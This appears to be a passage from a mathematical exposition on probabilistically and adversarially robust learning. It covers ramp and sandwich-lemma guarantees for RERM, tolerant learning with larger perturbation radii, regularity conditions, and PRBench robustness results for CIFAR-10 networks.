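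The four points on a line from the introductory example show a milder version. The threshold $h_{2.5}$ errs on a quarter of the perturbations at two of the points, and $h_4$ errs on all the perturbations at one point. With $\mu$ uniform, their average losses are:

| Loss | $h_{2.5}$ | $h_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Ramp, $\rho=0.3$ | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Threshold loss, $\rho=0.3$ | 0 | 0.25 |
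| Average-case | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Squared | 0.125 | 1 |

No threshold has a lower ramp loss than $h_4$, so ERM with the ramp may well return it, even though $h_{2.5}$ has zero threshold loss at the same $\rho$. The ramp is concave in $p$, so the first few errors at a point add the most loss, and once $p$ reaches $\rho$ further errors add none. Its minimisers therefore tend to concentrate their errors at a few points instead of making a few errors at many. The squared loss is convex in $p$, so its minimisers tend to spread their errors over many points.

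Bungert and colleagues raise a different problem, which also affects the original threshold loss. A classifier can mislabel the data point itself and still have almost no loss, as long as it is right on nearly all the perturbations. They draw a classifier in which a thin spike of the wrong label reaches exactly to a data point, yet the threshold loss is zero. The ramp loss is positive for this classifier, but very small if the spike's volume is small.

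Their remedy is to set the loss to 1 whenever the classifier errs at $x$ itself, and to use the relaxed loss otherwise. When the relaxed loss is the ramp, the new loss is the larger of the ordinary 0–1 loss and the ramp, so its Rademacher complexity is at most the sum of their complexities. Both of these go to zero as the sample grows, so VC classes remain properly learnable under this stricter version of the ramp.

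Bungert and colleagues also found a technical advantage of concave losses. They proved that a best classifier exists for the ramp loss over a large family of classifiers. For the threshold loss, they could prove this only by also allowing classifiers with outputs between the two labels.

### Averaging can tame an infinite class

Finite VC dimension is sufficient for these losses, but for some perturbations it isn't necessary. Raman and colleagues take the classifiers

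$$h_\omega(x)=\mathrm{sign}(\sin(\omega x))$$

on the real line, with one hypothesis for each real $\omega$ and the convention that $\mathrm{sign}(0)=1$. This is a standard example of infinite VC dimension with a single parameter: on suitable points, a large enough frequency $\omega$ can produce any labelling.

Now let a perturbation multiply $x$ by a number $c$ drawn uniformly from $[-1,1]$. Sine is an odd function, so for $\omega\neq0$ the outputs at $cx$ and $-cx$ cancel, and the average output is 0 at every $x$ except $x=0$, where it is 1. For $\omega=0$, the average is 1 everywhere. The infinitely many hypotheses therefore give only two average-output functions, and the learner only has to choose between them. Order $(L^2+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough.

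This result is less impressive than it sounds, because learning is easy when almost all the hypotheses are equally bad. Every hypothesis with $\omega\neq0$ errs on half of the perturbations of every nonzero point. The perturbations are also drastic, since they can turn $x$ into $-x$.

Less drastic perturbations can have the same effect. Suppose the inputs lie in a bounded interval and each is shifted by an amount drawn uniformly from $[-r, r]$. Since $h_\omega$ is a square wave, its complete periods within the window of length $2r$ cancel. For $\omega>0$, its average output is therefore at most $\pi/(2r\omega)$ in absolute value, which is nearly zero at high frequencies. The low-frequency functions change sign only a limited number of times on the interval, so they form a class of finite VC dimension. The whole class is again properly learnable under every Lipschitz loss.

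Raman and colleagues see a trade-off between the complexity of $\mathcal H$ and the complexity of the perturbations. A suitable choice of perturbations and measure can smooth out the complexity of $\mathcal H$, and if $\mathcal H$ has finite VC dimension, the complexity of the perturbations is not a problem.

### Training with averaged losses

In practice, one trains networks on the cross-entropy of randomly perturbed images, or on its CVaR, rather than on a function of the error share. *PRBench* compares such methods with adversarial training on 229 models. These are its results for a residual network of 18 layers on CIFAR-10, in per cent except for the last column. "Robust" means correct on at least 99% of uniform random perturbations of size up to 0.03:

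| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under C&W attack | Robust, among correctly classified images | Robust, among all images | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 0.00 | 89.82 | 85.2 | 3 |
| Uniform random noise | 94.17 | 0.02 | 94.90 | 89.4 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 0.00 | 92.56 | 83.2 | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 49.18 | 98.01 | 82.2 | 30 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.55 | 47.06 | 98.14 | 85.9 | 27 |

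C&W is the Carlini–Wagner attack, and KL-PGD is a variant of PGD training that finds its perturbations with a different loss. The fifth column is the product of the second and the fourth.

*PRBench* concludes that adversarial training gives probabilistic robustness "for free" and usually beats the methods designed for it. That conclusion rests on the fourth column, which leaves out the images that each network gets wrong without any noise, and adversarial training gets many more images wrong in this way. When all images are counted, plain training on random noise does best, and it takes no longer than standard training. However, it does not help against an attacker, since the noise-trained network's accuracy under the C&W attack is practically zero.

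Adversarial training holds up better when the noise is stronger at test time than in training. With uniform noise up to 0.12, the PGD-trained network classifies about 80% of perturbations correctly, averaged over all images and counting originally misclassified images as failures. The network trained on uniform noise gets about 66%. But training on Gaussian noise also reaches about 80%, so the type of noise matters too.

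CVaR training looks worse in *PRBench* than in the experiments of Robey and colleagues, in both clean accuracy and robustness. *PRBench* corrected what it describes as a flaw in their robustness measure, but that can't explain the lower clean accuracy, which is probably due to different training settings. The running times also differ, with CVaR training taking about twice as long per epoch as PGD in *PRBench*.

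The generalisation gaps go in the direction the theorem would suggest. The average share of harmless perturbations differs between training and test data by 4.8 points for noise training, 3.9 for CVaR and 11.4 for PGD. For PGD training, accuracy under a PGD attack differs by 25 points. Still, the theorem can't account for these numbers, because the VC dimension of a network this size is far too large for the bound to be informative with 50,000 images.

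*PRBench* offers an explanation based on the stability of gradient descent. The explanation relies on a proposition that the CVaR objective is smooth in the network's weights, with a smoothness constant that doesn't depend on $\rho$. The proposition can't hold in general, because CVaR approaches the largest loss over the perturbations as $\rho$ falls to zero, and the maximum of smooth functions can have kinks.

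## What does robust training guarantee against a stricter benchmark?

RERM has a guarantee on every VC class, including those that no proper learner can robustly learn. The guarantee counts an error for RERM's hypothesis at a point only if it is wrong on more than a share $\rho$ of the point's perturbations, but counts one for the best hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ if it is wrong on any of them. With enough data, RERM's hypothesis errs at few more points than the best hypothesis by these standards. Raman and colleagues proved this with a lemma they call sandwich uniform convergence, which applies when a learner trains on a strict loss and is judged by a weaker one.

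### The sandwich lemma

The guarantee compares two losses with values between 0 and 1, a strict loss and a weak loss that never exceeds it. The learner returns the hypothesis $\hat h$ in $\mathcal H$ with the least average strict loss on the training sample. If some third loss always lies between the two and converges uniformly, then with high probability the expected weak loss of $\hat h$ is at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest expected strict loss in $\mathcal H$.

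To prove it, write $L$ for expected loss and $\hat L$ for training loss, and let $h^*$ be the hypothesis with the lowest expected strict loss. (If there is no lowest, take one arbitrarily close to the infimum.) Then

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{weak}}(\hat h)&\le L_{\text{mid}}(\hat h)\\
&\le \hat L_{\text{mid}}(\hat h)+\tfrac\varepsilon2\\
&\le \hat L_{\text{strict}}(\hat h)+\tfrac\varepsilon2\\
&\le \hat L_{\text{strict}}(h^*)+\tfrac\varepsilon2\\
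&\le L_{\text{strict}}(h^*)+\varepsilon .
\end{aligned}$$

The first and third lines follow from the ordering of the losses, and the fourth holds because $\hat h$ minimises the strict training loss. The second line needs uniform convergence because $\hat h$ depends on the sample. The last line concerns only $h^*$, which doesn't depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough. This step adds on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ examples to the number that uniform convergence requires.

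The chain does not use the gap between the strict training loss of $\hat h$ and its expected strict loss, so that gap can be arbitrarily large. The middle loss appears only in the proof, so the learner never has to compute it.

Raman and colleagues point out that a special case was already implicit in margin theory. There the weak loss is the ordinary 0–1 loss, and the strict loss also counts an error when the classifier is correct but its margin is below $\theta$. The margin loss $\varphi_\theta$ lies between them.

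### Comparing with a stricter level

Some VC classes have no proper learner under the $\rho$-probabilistic robust loss. Raman and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the learner's loss at level $\rho$ with the best hypothesis's loss at a stricter level $\rho^*<\rho$. Their learner minimises the average loss at level $\rho^*$ on the training sample.

Let $p$ again be the share of perturbations on which $h$ errs. The middle loss is the ramp

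$$\min\Big(1,\;\max\Big(0,\;\frac{p-\rho^*}{\rho-\rho^*}\Big)\Big),$$

which is 0 up to $\rho^*$, rises linearly, and is 1 from $\rho$ onwards. It is never below the loss at level $\rho$ and never above the loss at level $\rho^*$. As a function of the label times the average output, its slope is at most $1/(2(\rho-\rho^*))$, so it converges uniformly on every VC class, like all Lipschitz losses. Write $R^\rho_\mu$ for expected $\rho$-probabilistic robust loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

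$$R^{\rho}_\mu(\hat h)\;\le\;\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}R^{\rho^*}_\mu(h)+\varepsilon$$

once the number of examples is of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{d}{(\rho-\rho^*)^2}\ln\frac1{(\rho-\rho^*)\varepsilon}+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

This bound grows quickly as the gap between the levels narrows. With the unstated constant set to 1 and the $\delta$ term left out, it gives about 2 million examples for $d=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\rho=0.10$ and $\rho^*=0.05$, and about 69 million if $\rho^*$ is 0.09 instead.

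A gap between $\rho^*$ and $\rho$ limits the sample sizes for which the sliver construction defeats a learner. In the class of slivers, every hypothesis errs on a common region with a 0.10 share of each ball, and on an extra sliver in the balls where it must fail. If $\rho^*=0.10$ and $\rho=0.105$, a hypothesis with a sliver smaller than 0.005 passes at level $\rho$, so only larger slivers can make it fail. Each ball has room for fewer than 180 of those. The construction needs 165 slivers per ball to defeat a learner with four examples, which fit, but 1,001 to defeat a learner with five, which do not. Without a gap, the slivers could be as small as necessary, so the construction worked for every sample size.

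### Plain RERM

If the benchmark is the best worst-case risk in $\mathcal H$, the learner can simply run RERM. The middle loss is the ramp from 0 to $\rho$, which is $\min(p/\rho,1)$. It never exceeds the worst-case loss, because whenever $p$ is positive, $h$ errs on at least one perturbation. The lemma then gives

$$R^{\rho}_\mu(\mathrm{RERM}(S))\;\le\;R^*_{\mathcal U}+\varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, from a number of examples of order

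$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{d}{\rho^2}\ln\frac1{\rho\varepsilon}+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

Neither RERM nor the sample size depends on $\mu$, so one can choose the noise distribution for the evaluation after training, as long as one does so without looking at the data.

Raman and colleagues suggest solving this bound for $\rho$ when the sample size is given. With a million examples, $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and again with the constant set to 1 and no $\delta$ term, the equation is

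$$\frac{\ln(10/\rho)}{\rho^2}=1000,$$

so $\rho\approx0.07$. If the best robust risk in $\mathcal H$ is 0.05, for instance, then at no more than 15% of points does the learned classifier err on more than 7% of the perturbations.

### Why the impossibility theorem still holds

This guarantee covers even the classes on which Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that RERM and every other proper learner fail. In block $m$ of their construction, with ordinary balls and $\mu$ uniform on each ball, RERM has an expected robust risk of at least 1/4 after $m$ examples for some choice of the hidden set. But its errors are isolated points with probability zero under $\mu$, so its probabilistic robust risk is 0 for every $\rho$ and it satisfies the weak guarantee.

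The lemma cannot extend this to a worst-case guarantee. If the weak loss were also the worst-case loss, the middle loss would have to equal it, but the worst-case loss does not converge uniformly on these classes. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) avoids this problem by using an improper learner. The sandwich lemma applies to RERM, but gives a weaker guarantee than the worst-case one.

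The errors can also have positive probability. In the construction for bounded linear classifiers, they fill a cap of a sphere. For $m=10$, each perturbation set consists of about ten million cells, and some classifiers err only within one cell. If the cells have equal area and $\mu$ is uniform, such a classifier errs on at most one ten-millionth of any perturbation set. A larger sample requires more cells, so the share of harmful perturbations shrinks as the learner gets more data.

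### One measure or all of them

Raman and colleagues call the guarantee for RERM measure-independent. The algorithm and the sample size don't depend on the measure, but the measure has to be fixed before the sample is drawn. For each $\mu$, the guarantee fails on a set of samples with probability at most $\delta$. This set can differ between measures, so with infinitely many measures, the guarantee may fail on every sample for some measure.

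If the guarantee did hold for all measures at once, RERM would be a robust learner. After training, let $g$ be a rule that moves each $x$ to a point in $\mathcal U(x)$ where $\hat h$ errs, if there is one, and let $\mu$ put all its probability on $g$. The share of errors at each point is then 0 or 1, so the $\rho$-probabilistic loss of $\hat h$ equals its worst-case loss. The guarantee would read

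$$R_{\mathcal U}(\hat h)\le R^*_{\mathcal U}+\varepsilon ,$$

which is impossible for some VC classes.

Since $\mu$ is a distribution over a fixed set of perturbation functions, $g$ must belong to that set. If the functions are shifts by a fixed vector, $g$ may not be one of them. But one can build the hard class so that all private points of a hypothesis lie at the same offset from their centres. A single shift then reaches all of that hypothesis's errors, so the argument still holds.

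We can easily cover a finite list of $N$ measures at once by replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/N$, which adds order $\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ examples. For a thousand noise distributions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 700 more examples, up to constants.

### Is the factor $1/\rho^2$ necessary?

The factor $1/\rho^2$ in the bound for RERM comes from the slope of the ramp, and a different middle loss reduces it to a logarithm. Raman and colleagues do not give this version of the bound, but it follows from their lemma and the counting argument for finite perturbation sets.

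For the purposes of the proof, imagine drawing $K$ random perturbations of every example from $\mu$. Let the middle loss be 1 if $h$ errs on at least one of the $K$ draws. It has the three properties that the chain needs, one of them only approximately:

- It never exceeds the worst-case loss, since every draw is an allowed perturbation.
- If $h$ errs on more than a share $\rho$ of the perturbations of $x$, all $K$ draws miss those errors with probability at most $(1-\rho)^K\le e^{-\rho K}$. The expected middle loss is therefore at most $e^{-\rho K}$ below the expected $\rho$-probabilistic loss.
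- It converges uniformly. The draws for $m$ examples contain at most $mK$ points, so by Sauer's lemma $\mathcal H$ produces at most $(emK/d)^d$ patterns of loss on them.

Choosing $K=\ln(4/\varepsilon)/\rho$ makes the shortfall $\varepsilon/4$. For small $\rho$, RERM then needs a number of examples of order

$$\frac{d\ln K+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

in which $\rho$ appears only inside the logarithm. The learner still runs plain RERM and never makes the draws.

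With a million examples, $d=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, standard inequalities with explicit constants put the excess over $R^*_{\mathcal U}$ at about 0.06 for $\rho=10^{-6}$. The ramp gave a much larger $\rho$, about 0.07, for an excess of 0.1, even with a favourable constant.

A proper learner cannot avoid the logarithm. The sliver class without common regions shows this when every sliver is larger than $\rho$, so that each one counts as a failure. At $\rho = 10^{-6}$, a ball has room for the 245,157 slivers the construction needs for $m=8$, but not the 1.6 million it needs for $m=9$, so eight examples are too few for any proper learner. In general, the largest $m$ for which the slivers fit grows in proportion to $\ln(1/\rho)$.

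The same idea works for the two levels $\rho^*$ and $\rho$. Let the middle loss be 1 if $h$ errs on more than a share $(\rho+\rho^*)/2$ of the $K$ draws, with $K$ of order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(\rho-\rho^*)^2$. The number of examples then grows only with the logarithm of $1/(\rho-\rho^*)$. Here the learner can also make the draws and minimise this loss directly, so it doesn't need the exact error shares. However, it may need many draws. With $\rho=0.10$ and $\rho^*=0.09$, reducing the chance of a misleading count to 1% takes about 90,000 draws per example.

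A very small $\rho$ also makes the choice of measure matter less. Suppose RERM meets the guarantee under the uniform measure at level $\rho/M$, and an opponent then picks another measure whose density is at most $M$ times the uniform density. If $\hat h$ errs on more than a share $\rho$ under the new measure, it errs on more than a share $\rho/M$ under the uniform one. The guarantee at level $\rho$ therefore holds for all such measures at once, even if the opponent chooses after seeing $\hat h$. This requires on the order of $d\ln M/\varepsilon^2$ more examples. No $M$ covers a measure concentrated on a single point, because such a measure has no density.

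### How much the guarantee is worth

The best worst-case risk can be a poor benchmark. In the sliver class with common regions, it is 1, so the guarantee holds trivially, even though one hypothesis has zero loss at $\rho=0.10$ on each hard distribution.

The four points on a line give a less contrived case. Suppose the data are uniform on these points and $\mu$ is uniform on each interval. With enough data, RERM returns a threshold with the lowest robust risk, 1/4. Each such threshold errs on at least half of the perturbations of one point, so its risk at $\rho=0.3$ is also 1/4. RERM rejects $h_{2.5}$, which has risk 0 at that level. Someone who cares only about random perturbations would therefore do better to train for them.

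Results for trained networks fit the pattern the lemma describes. The lemma's chain implies that the probabilistic risk on new data should be at most the robust training error plus a small term. The percentages below are *PRBench* results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. TRADES and ALP are forms of adversarial training that also penalise differences between the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images. AutoAttack is a stronger attack than PGD.

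| Training | Training error under PGD attack | Test images that fail at $\rho=0.01$ | Test error under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0 | 14.8 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 25.5 | 17.8 | 53.7 |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 30.7 | 18.1 | 51.0 |
| Adversarial (ALP) | 37.5 | 27.6 | 51.6 |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 37.0 | 14.1 | 55.2 |

The second column is 100 minus the sum of the test accuracy and the reported generalisation gap. In the third, an image counts as a failure if the network misclassifies it without noise.

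In every adversarially trained network, the worst-case error is well above its training value on new images, while the probabilistic error on those images stays below the worst-case training error. But the VC dimension of such a network is far too large for the theorem to explain this. The standard network also fails on few test images under random noise, although its robust training error is 100%, so a low probabilistic risk does not require a low robust training error. Most of the probabilistic error comes from images that the networks misclassify even without noise. The PGD-trained network misclassifies 16.2% of the test images before any perturbation, and noise adds less than two percentage points.

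The guarantee offers little protection against an adversary who searches for perturbations that cause errors, because in high dimensions even a classifier that errs on only one perturbation in a million can have its decision boundary close to the input.

In 2023, Raman and colleagues also had an advantage in sample size, since their bound was linear in $d$ while the best bound for worst-case learning could be exponential. Hanneke and Shaeiri's improper learner has since removed that advantage. It comes within $\varepsilon$ of the same benchmark under the worst-case loss itself, also with a sample size linear in $d$. RERM's remaining advantages are that it runs once and returns a member of the class.

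## Does comparing with a slightly larger perturbation set restore proper learning?

Comparing with a slightly larger perturbation set does not restore proper learning for every VC class. A hypothesis can make its errors so close to the data points that they count at both the learner's radius and the benchmark's larger one, in which case the larger radius does not help a proper learner. Proper learning does work if hypotheses can only err on regions of some minimum size. For other classes, a learner can run RERM once on the larger balls and smooth the result, which gives a classifier close to a member of the class.

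### A benchmark with a larger radius

A tolerant learner is evaluated on the ball $\mathcal U(x)$ of radius $r$, while its benchmark is evaluated on the ball $\mathcal V(x)$ of radius $(1+\gamma)r$. Realizability now means that some hypothesis has zero robust risk on the larger balls.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner introduced this setting in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2023). They argue that there is little point in matching the best risk at exactly radius $r$, because nobody knows exactly how small a perturbation must be to leave the true label unchanged, which makes the choice of $r$ somewhat arbitrary. They had already used tolerance in 2020 to certify robustness, and in 2021 Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro gave a guarantee of this kind for a learner that sees the unlabelled test points in advance. Their benchmark is the best risk under two successive perturbations, which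 for balls amounts to $\gamma=1$.

The first learner in the 2023 paper follows a method common in practice. It moves each training point to a random position in its larger ball and runs ordinary ERM on the moved points. It then smooths the resulting classifier by giving each point $z$ the majority label over the ball of radius $\gamma r$ around $z$. The learner runs ERM only once, but in $n$ dimensions it needs about $3(1+1/\gamma)^n$ times as many examples as ordinary learning. For $n=10$ and $\gamma=0.1$, that is about 78 billion times as many.

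Without tolerance, the recipe can fail no matter how much data there is. Ashtiani and colleagues put a positive point at $-1$ and a negative point at $1$, and let the adversary move each by any distance less than 1. Only the threshold at exactly 0 has zero robust risk. Random perturbations almost surely leave a gap around 0, so ERM can return a threshold slightly to one side, which has robust risk 1/2. Smoothing doesn't help, because it leaves the threshold unchanged.

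Their second learner avoids the exponential factor by using boosting and sample compression:

1. Replace each training example by all the points in its larger ball.
2. Boost hypotheses from $\mathcal H$, each fitted to roughly $d$ training examples, until their vote errs on at most a share $\beta=\frac13\big(\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\big)^n$ of every larger ball. This takes $18\ln(2m/\beta)$ rounds.
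3. Smooth the vote over balls of radius $\gamma r$.

A ball of radius $\gamma r$ fills a share $3\beta$ of a ball of radius $(1+\gamma)r$. The vote therefore errs on at most a third of any ball of radius $\gamma r$ centred within $r$ of a training point, so the smoothed vote correctly classifies every allowed perturbation of every training example. Boosting reduces the error exponentially with the number of rounds, so the number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically in $1/\beta$. With $n=10$, $\gamma=0.1$ and $m=1000$, about 590 rounds are enough.

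One can rebuild the vote from order $d\ln(m/\beta)$ training examples, up to logarithmic factors, so it generalises. In the realizable setting, the number of examples needed is at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,n\ln(1+1/\gamma)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

and in the agnostic setting $\varepsilon^2$ replaces $\varepsilon$. This was linear in $d$ at a time when the best bound without tolerance could be exponential in $d$. But both the vote and the smoothing can take the output outside the class.

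### Errors close to the data

In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues showed that proper learning can be impossible even with tolerance. For every $g>0$, some class of VC dimension 1 has no proper tolerant learner for any $\gamma$ up to $g$. This holds when the perturbation sets are ordinary balls in any dimension, even in the realizable setting.

A larger benchmark radius helps a proper learner when errors lie at distances between $r$ and $(1+\gamma)r$ from the input, because these errors count against the benchmark but not the learner. If all errors lie within the smaller ball, every hypothesis has the same loss at both radii, so tolerance makes no difference.

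Their class modifies the construction of Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro. The centres $x_i$ lie on the real line, more than $2(1+g)r$ apart, so that even the larger balls are disjoint. Each hypothesis has its own prime number $p$. In every ball where it must fail, it gives the wrong label at

$$x_i+\frac rp,\quad x_i+\frac r{p^2},\quad x_i+\frac r{p^3},\ \dots$$

and the right label everywhere else. Powers of different primes never coincide, so no two hypotheses err at the same point, and the VC dimension is 1. The errors approach $x_i$, so the hypothesis fails on every ball around $x_i$, however small. A proper learner would still fail if we tested it at radius $r/1000$ and kept the benchmark at $(1+g)r$.

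The rest of the proof follows the 2019 proof but leaves out a step. When the classes for different sample sizes are joined, each hypothesis must also give the wrong label at the centres of all other blocks, as in the 2019 class.

One can also remove the limit $g$. If the centres in block $m$ are more than $2(1+m)r$ apart, then for any $\gamma$ the larger balls are disjoint in every block with $m\ge\gamma$. Proper learners then fail on the same class at every tolerance.

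### Classes without isolated errors

Bhattacharjee and colleagues rule out such errors with a condition they call regularity. A class is $\alpha$-regular if, for every hypothesis $h$ in the class and every point $x$, $h$ is constant on some closed ball of radius $\alpha$ that contains $x$. The ball need not be centred at $x$. So if $h$ errs at a perturbed point, it errs on a whole ball containing that point.

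Linear classifiers are $\alpha$-regular for every $\alpha$. A classifier that answers $+1$ inside a disc and $-1$ outside is $\alpha$-regular if the disc has radius at least $\alpha$. More generally, Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a classifier is $\alpha$-regular if its decision boundary is smooth and every point within distance $2\alpha$ of the boundary has a unique nearest boundary point. Sharp corners violate regularity, since no ball inside a square contains the square's corner. Axis-aligned rectangles are therefore not regular, and neither are most networks of rectified linear units, because their decision boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at an angle.

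Their algorithm, TolRERM, works for perturbation sets of any shape with diameter at most $D$. It treats the tolerance as a distance $\tau$ rather than a factor (for balls, $\tau=\gamma r$). Let $\mathcal U^s(x)$ contain all points within distance $s$ of $\mathcal U(x)$. The learner draws $s$ uniformly between $\varepsilon\delta\tau/7$ and $\tau$, runs RERM with the sets $\mathcal U^s(x)$, and returns the result. The benchmark is the best hypothesis on $\mathcal U^\tau$. For regular classes, the theorem gives a sample size of order

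$$\frac{d\,n}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{nD}{\varepsilon\delta\tau}.$$

The proof replaces the expanded sets with finite ones. If $h$ errs somewhere in $\mathcal U^{s-\kappa}(x)$, where $\kappa=\varepsilon\delta\tau/7$, then by regularity it errs on a ball of radius $\kappa/2$ inside $\mathcal U^s(x)$. Some set of order $(D/\kappa)^n$ points in $\mathcal U^s(x)$ has at least one point in every such ball. The loss on this finite set therefore lies between the losses on $\mathcal U^{s-\kappa}$ and $\mathcal U^s$. It also converges uniformly, because the robust loss class for $k$ perturbations has VC dimension of order $d\log k$.

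Because $s$ is chosen at random, the lowest training losses in $\mathcal H$ at the two radii are probably close. The lowest loss never decreases as $s$ grows and is at most 1, so it can rise by more than $\varepsilon/3$ over a step of length $\kappa$ for only a small share of the possible $s$. A random $s$ falls outside this share with probability at least $1-\delta/2$.

The sandwich lemma of Raman and colleagues makes the random radius unnecessary. Run RERM with the full sets $\mathcal U^\tau(x)$, and suppose the class is $\alpha$-regular with $\alpha\le\tau/2$. Any error in $\mathcal U(x)$ then lies in a ball of errors of radius $\alpha$ inside $\mathcal U^\tau(x)$, so a finite set of order $(1+D/\alpha)^n$ points (up to a constant factor in the base) again provides the middle loss. The lemma gives $R_{\mathcal U}(\hat h)\le R^*_{\mathcal U^\tau}+\varepsilon$ from order

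$$\frac{d\,n\ln(1+D/\alpha)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ gone from the logarithm that multiplies $d\,n$.

Some dependence on $\alpha$ is unavoidable. The theorem for TolRERM doesn't mention $\alpha$, but its proof assumes that $\alpha$ is at least the tolerance. Replacing each private error point in the hard class $\mathcal H_m$ on ordinary balls with a private error ball of radius $\alpha\le\gamma r$ gives an $\alpha$-regular class that still has VC dimension 1. At least $(r/2\alpha)^n$ disjoint error balls fit with centres within $r$ of each data point. Proper learners fail with $m$ examples as long as the $\binom{3m-1}{m-1}$ error balls fit, which they do for $m$ up to order $n\ln(r/2\alpha)$. For fixed $\varepsilon$ and small $\alpha$, this lower bound matches the upper bound up to constants.

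Since linear classifiers are regular, tolerance also makes the bounded linear classifiers properly learnable for all perturbation sets of bounded diameter. Without tolerance, this is impossible for some perturbation sets, but the tolerant guarantee for those sets can be trivial. In the construction that proves impossibility, each perturbation set is a union of cells on a sphere. If the cells are much smaller than $\tau$, expanding each union by $\tau$ may cover the entire sphere. Every classifier in the class then errs at every data point, so the benchmark is 1 and any classifier meets it.

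Bhattacharjee and colleagues also treat classes that aren't regular. They use finite unions of small balls instead of finite sets of points, so the VC dimension of the robust loss class for balls of a fixed radius replaces $d$ in the bound. If the same finite number bounds that dimension for every radius, TolRERM learns the class for any perturbation sets of bounded diameter. Axis-aligned rectangles, which aren't regular because of their corners, meet this condition.

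### Nice sets of perturbations

Raman and colleagues put a similar condition on the perturbation functions, using a distance between functions instead of between inputs. The learner's robust loss is measured over a smaller set of functions than the benchmark's. The smaller set is nice at scale $s$ if, for every $x$, every hypothesis $h$ and every $g$ in the smaller set, some ball of radius $s$ in the larger set contains $g$, and $h$ gives $x$ the same label under every perturbation in that ball.

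If $N$ balls of radius $s$ cover the relevant part of the larger set, their centres form the finite set for the middle loss. RERM on the larger set then meets the tolerant guarantee with order

$$\frac{d\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples. Halfspaces, the regions that linear classifiers label $+1$, are the standard example. Let the functions be shifts of length at most $r$ for the learner and $(1+\gamma)r$ for the benchmark. If a shift pushes $x$ to the wrong side of the boundary, one can extend it by $\gamma r/2$ away from the boundary and draw a ball of radius $\gamma r/2$ around the new shift. Every shift in this ball leaves $x$ on the wrong side, so the set is nice at scale $\gamma r/2$. The cover needs at most $(3+4/\gamma)^n$ balls.

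For halfspaces, $d=n+1$ and the bound is of order $n^2\ln(1+1/\gamma)/\varepsilon^2$, while RERM without tolerance needs only order $n/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithms.

The condition is more useful for perturbations with few degrees of freedom. Suppose the adversary may rotate an image by up to 10 degrees, and the benchmark faces rotations of up to 11 degrees. If every harmful rotation lies in a one-degree range of harmful rotations, the finite set needs only 21 rotations, and $\ln N$ is about 3 regardless of the number of pixels. Regularity in pixel space would introduce a factor $n$ in the thousands.

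### When the learner can only sample perturbations

All these learners run RERM on the larger sets, so they must know what those sets are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also consider a learner that can only request random points from the perturbation set of a given $x$, and they give a case in which it needs order $(D/\tau)^n$ requests.

The data consist of one positive and one negative point, each with a large ball as its perturbation set. The two balls don't meet. In a second version of the problem, each set also includes a small ball near the midpoint between the data points, and these two small balls overlap. The class has only two members. One separates the points at the midpoint, and the other labels everything near the data $-1$:

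| Perturbation sets | Robust risk of the separator | Robust risk of the other classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Large balls only | 0 | 1/2 |
| Large balls and small balls | 1 | 1/2 |

The learner has to find out whether the small balls exist. With $n=10$ and $D=100\tau$, fewer than one random point in 100 billion would reveal them.

The proposition is stated for "any learner", but its proof covers only learners that pick one of the two classifiers. A linear classifier with its boundary shifted by $4\tau$ towards the positive point has risk 0 in the first version and 1/2 in the second, the lowest possible in each, and a learner can output it without making any requests. The difficulty in this example therefore comes from requiring the learner to choose from a two-element class.

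### Smoothing one RERM

If hypotheses in the class may make isolated errors, a learner can remove these errors after training. In the realizable setting, the 2025 learner of Ashtiani and colleagues runs RERM once on the larger balls $\mathcal V(x)$ to get a hypothesis $\hat h$. It then labels each point $z$ with the majority label of $\hat h$ over the ball $\mathcal W(z)$ of radius $\gamma r$ around $z$.

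In one dimension, take a positive example at 0 with $r=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. The adversary can reach $[-1,1]$, the larger ball is $[-1.5,1.5]$, and the smoothed label at $z$ is the majority label over $[z-0.5,\,z+0.5]$. Three possible error sets for $\hat h$ lead to these outcomes:

| Where $\hat h$ errs | Largest share of errors in any window | Smoothed classifier on $[-1,1]$ |
|---|---|---|
| only at 0.4 | 0 | right everywhere |
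| from 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.3 | right everywhere |
| from 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.6 | wrong between 0.4 and 1.0 |

Smoothing removes the isolated error and the short interval of errors. It can't remove the long interval, but a few fixed points are enough to detect it. If each hypothesis's errors in $[-1.5,1.5]$ form a single interval, eight points spaced $1/3$ apart will include at least one error whenever that interval is at least $1/3$ long. If the interval is shorter, errors fill less than a third of every window, and the smoothed classifier is correct.

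For a general class, finite nets take the place of the eight points. The small ball $\mathcal W(z)$ fills a share $(\gamma/(1+\gamma))^n$ of $\mathcal V(x)$, and we let $\eta$ be one third of that share. An $\eta$-net is a finite set $\mathcal C(x)\subseteq\mathcal V(x)$ that includes an error of every hypothesis that errs on at least a share $\eta$ of $\mathcal V(x)$. By standard VC theory, a random sample of order $d\ln(1/\eta)/\eta$ points from $\mathcal V(x)$ is likely to be such a net, so one exists. (The paper leaves out the factor $\ln(1/\eta)$, which hardly matters because only the logarithm of the net's size enters the bound.)

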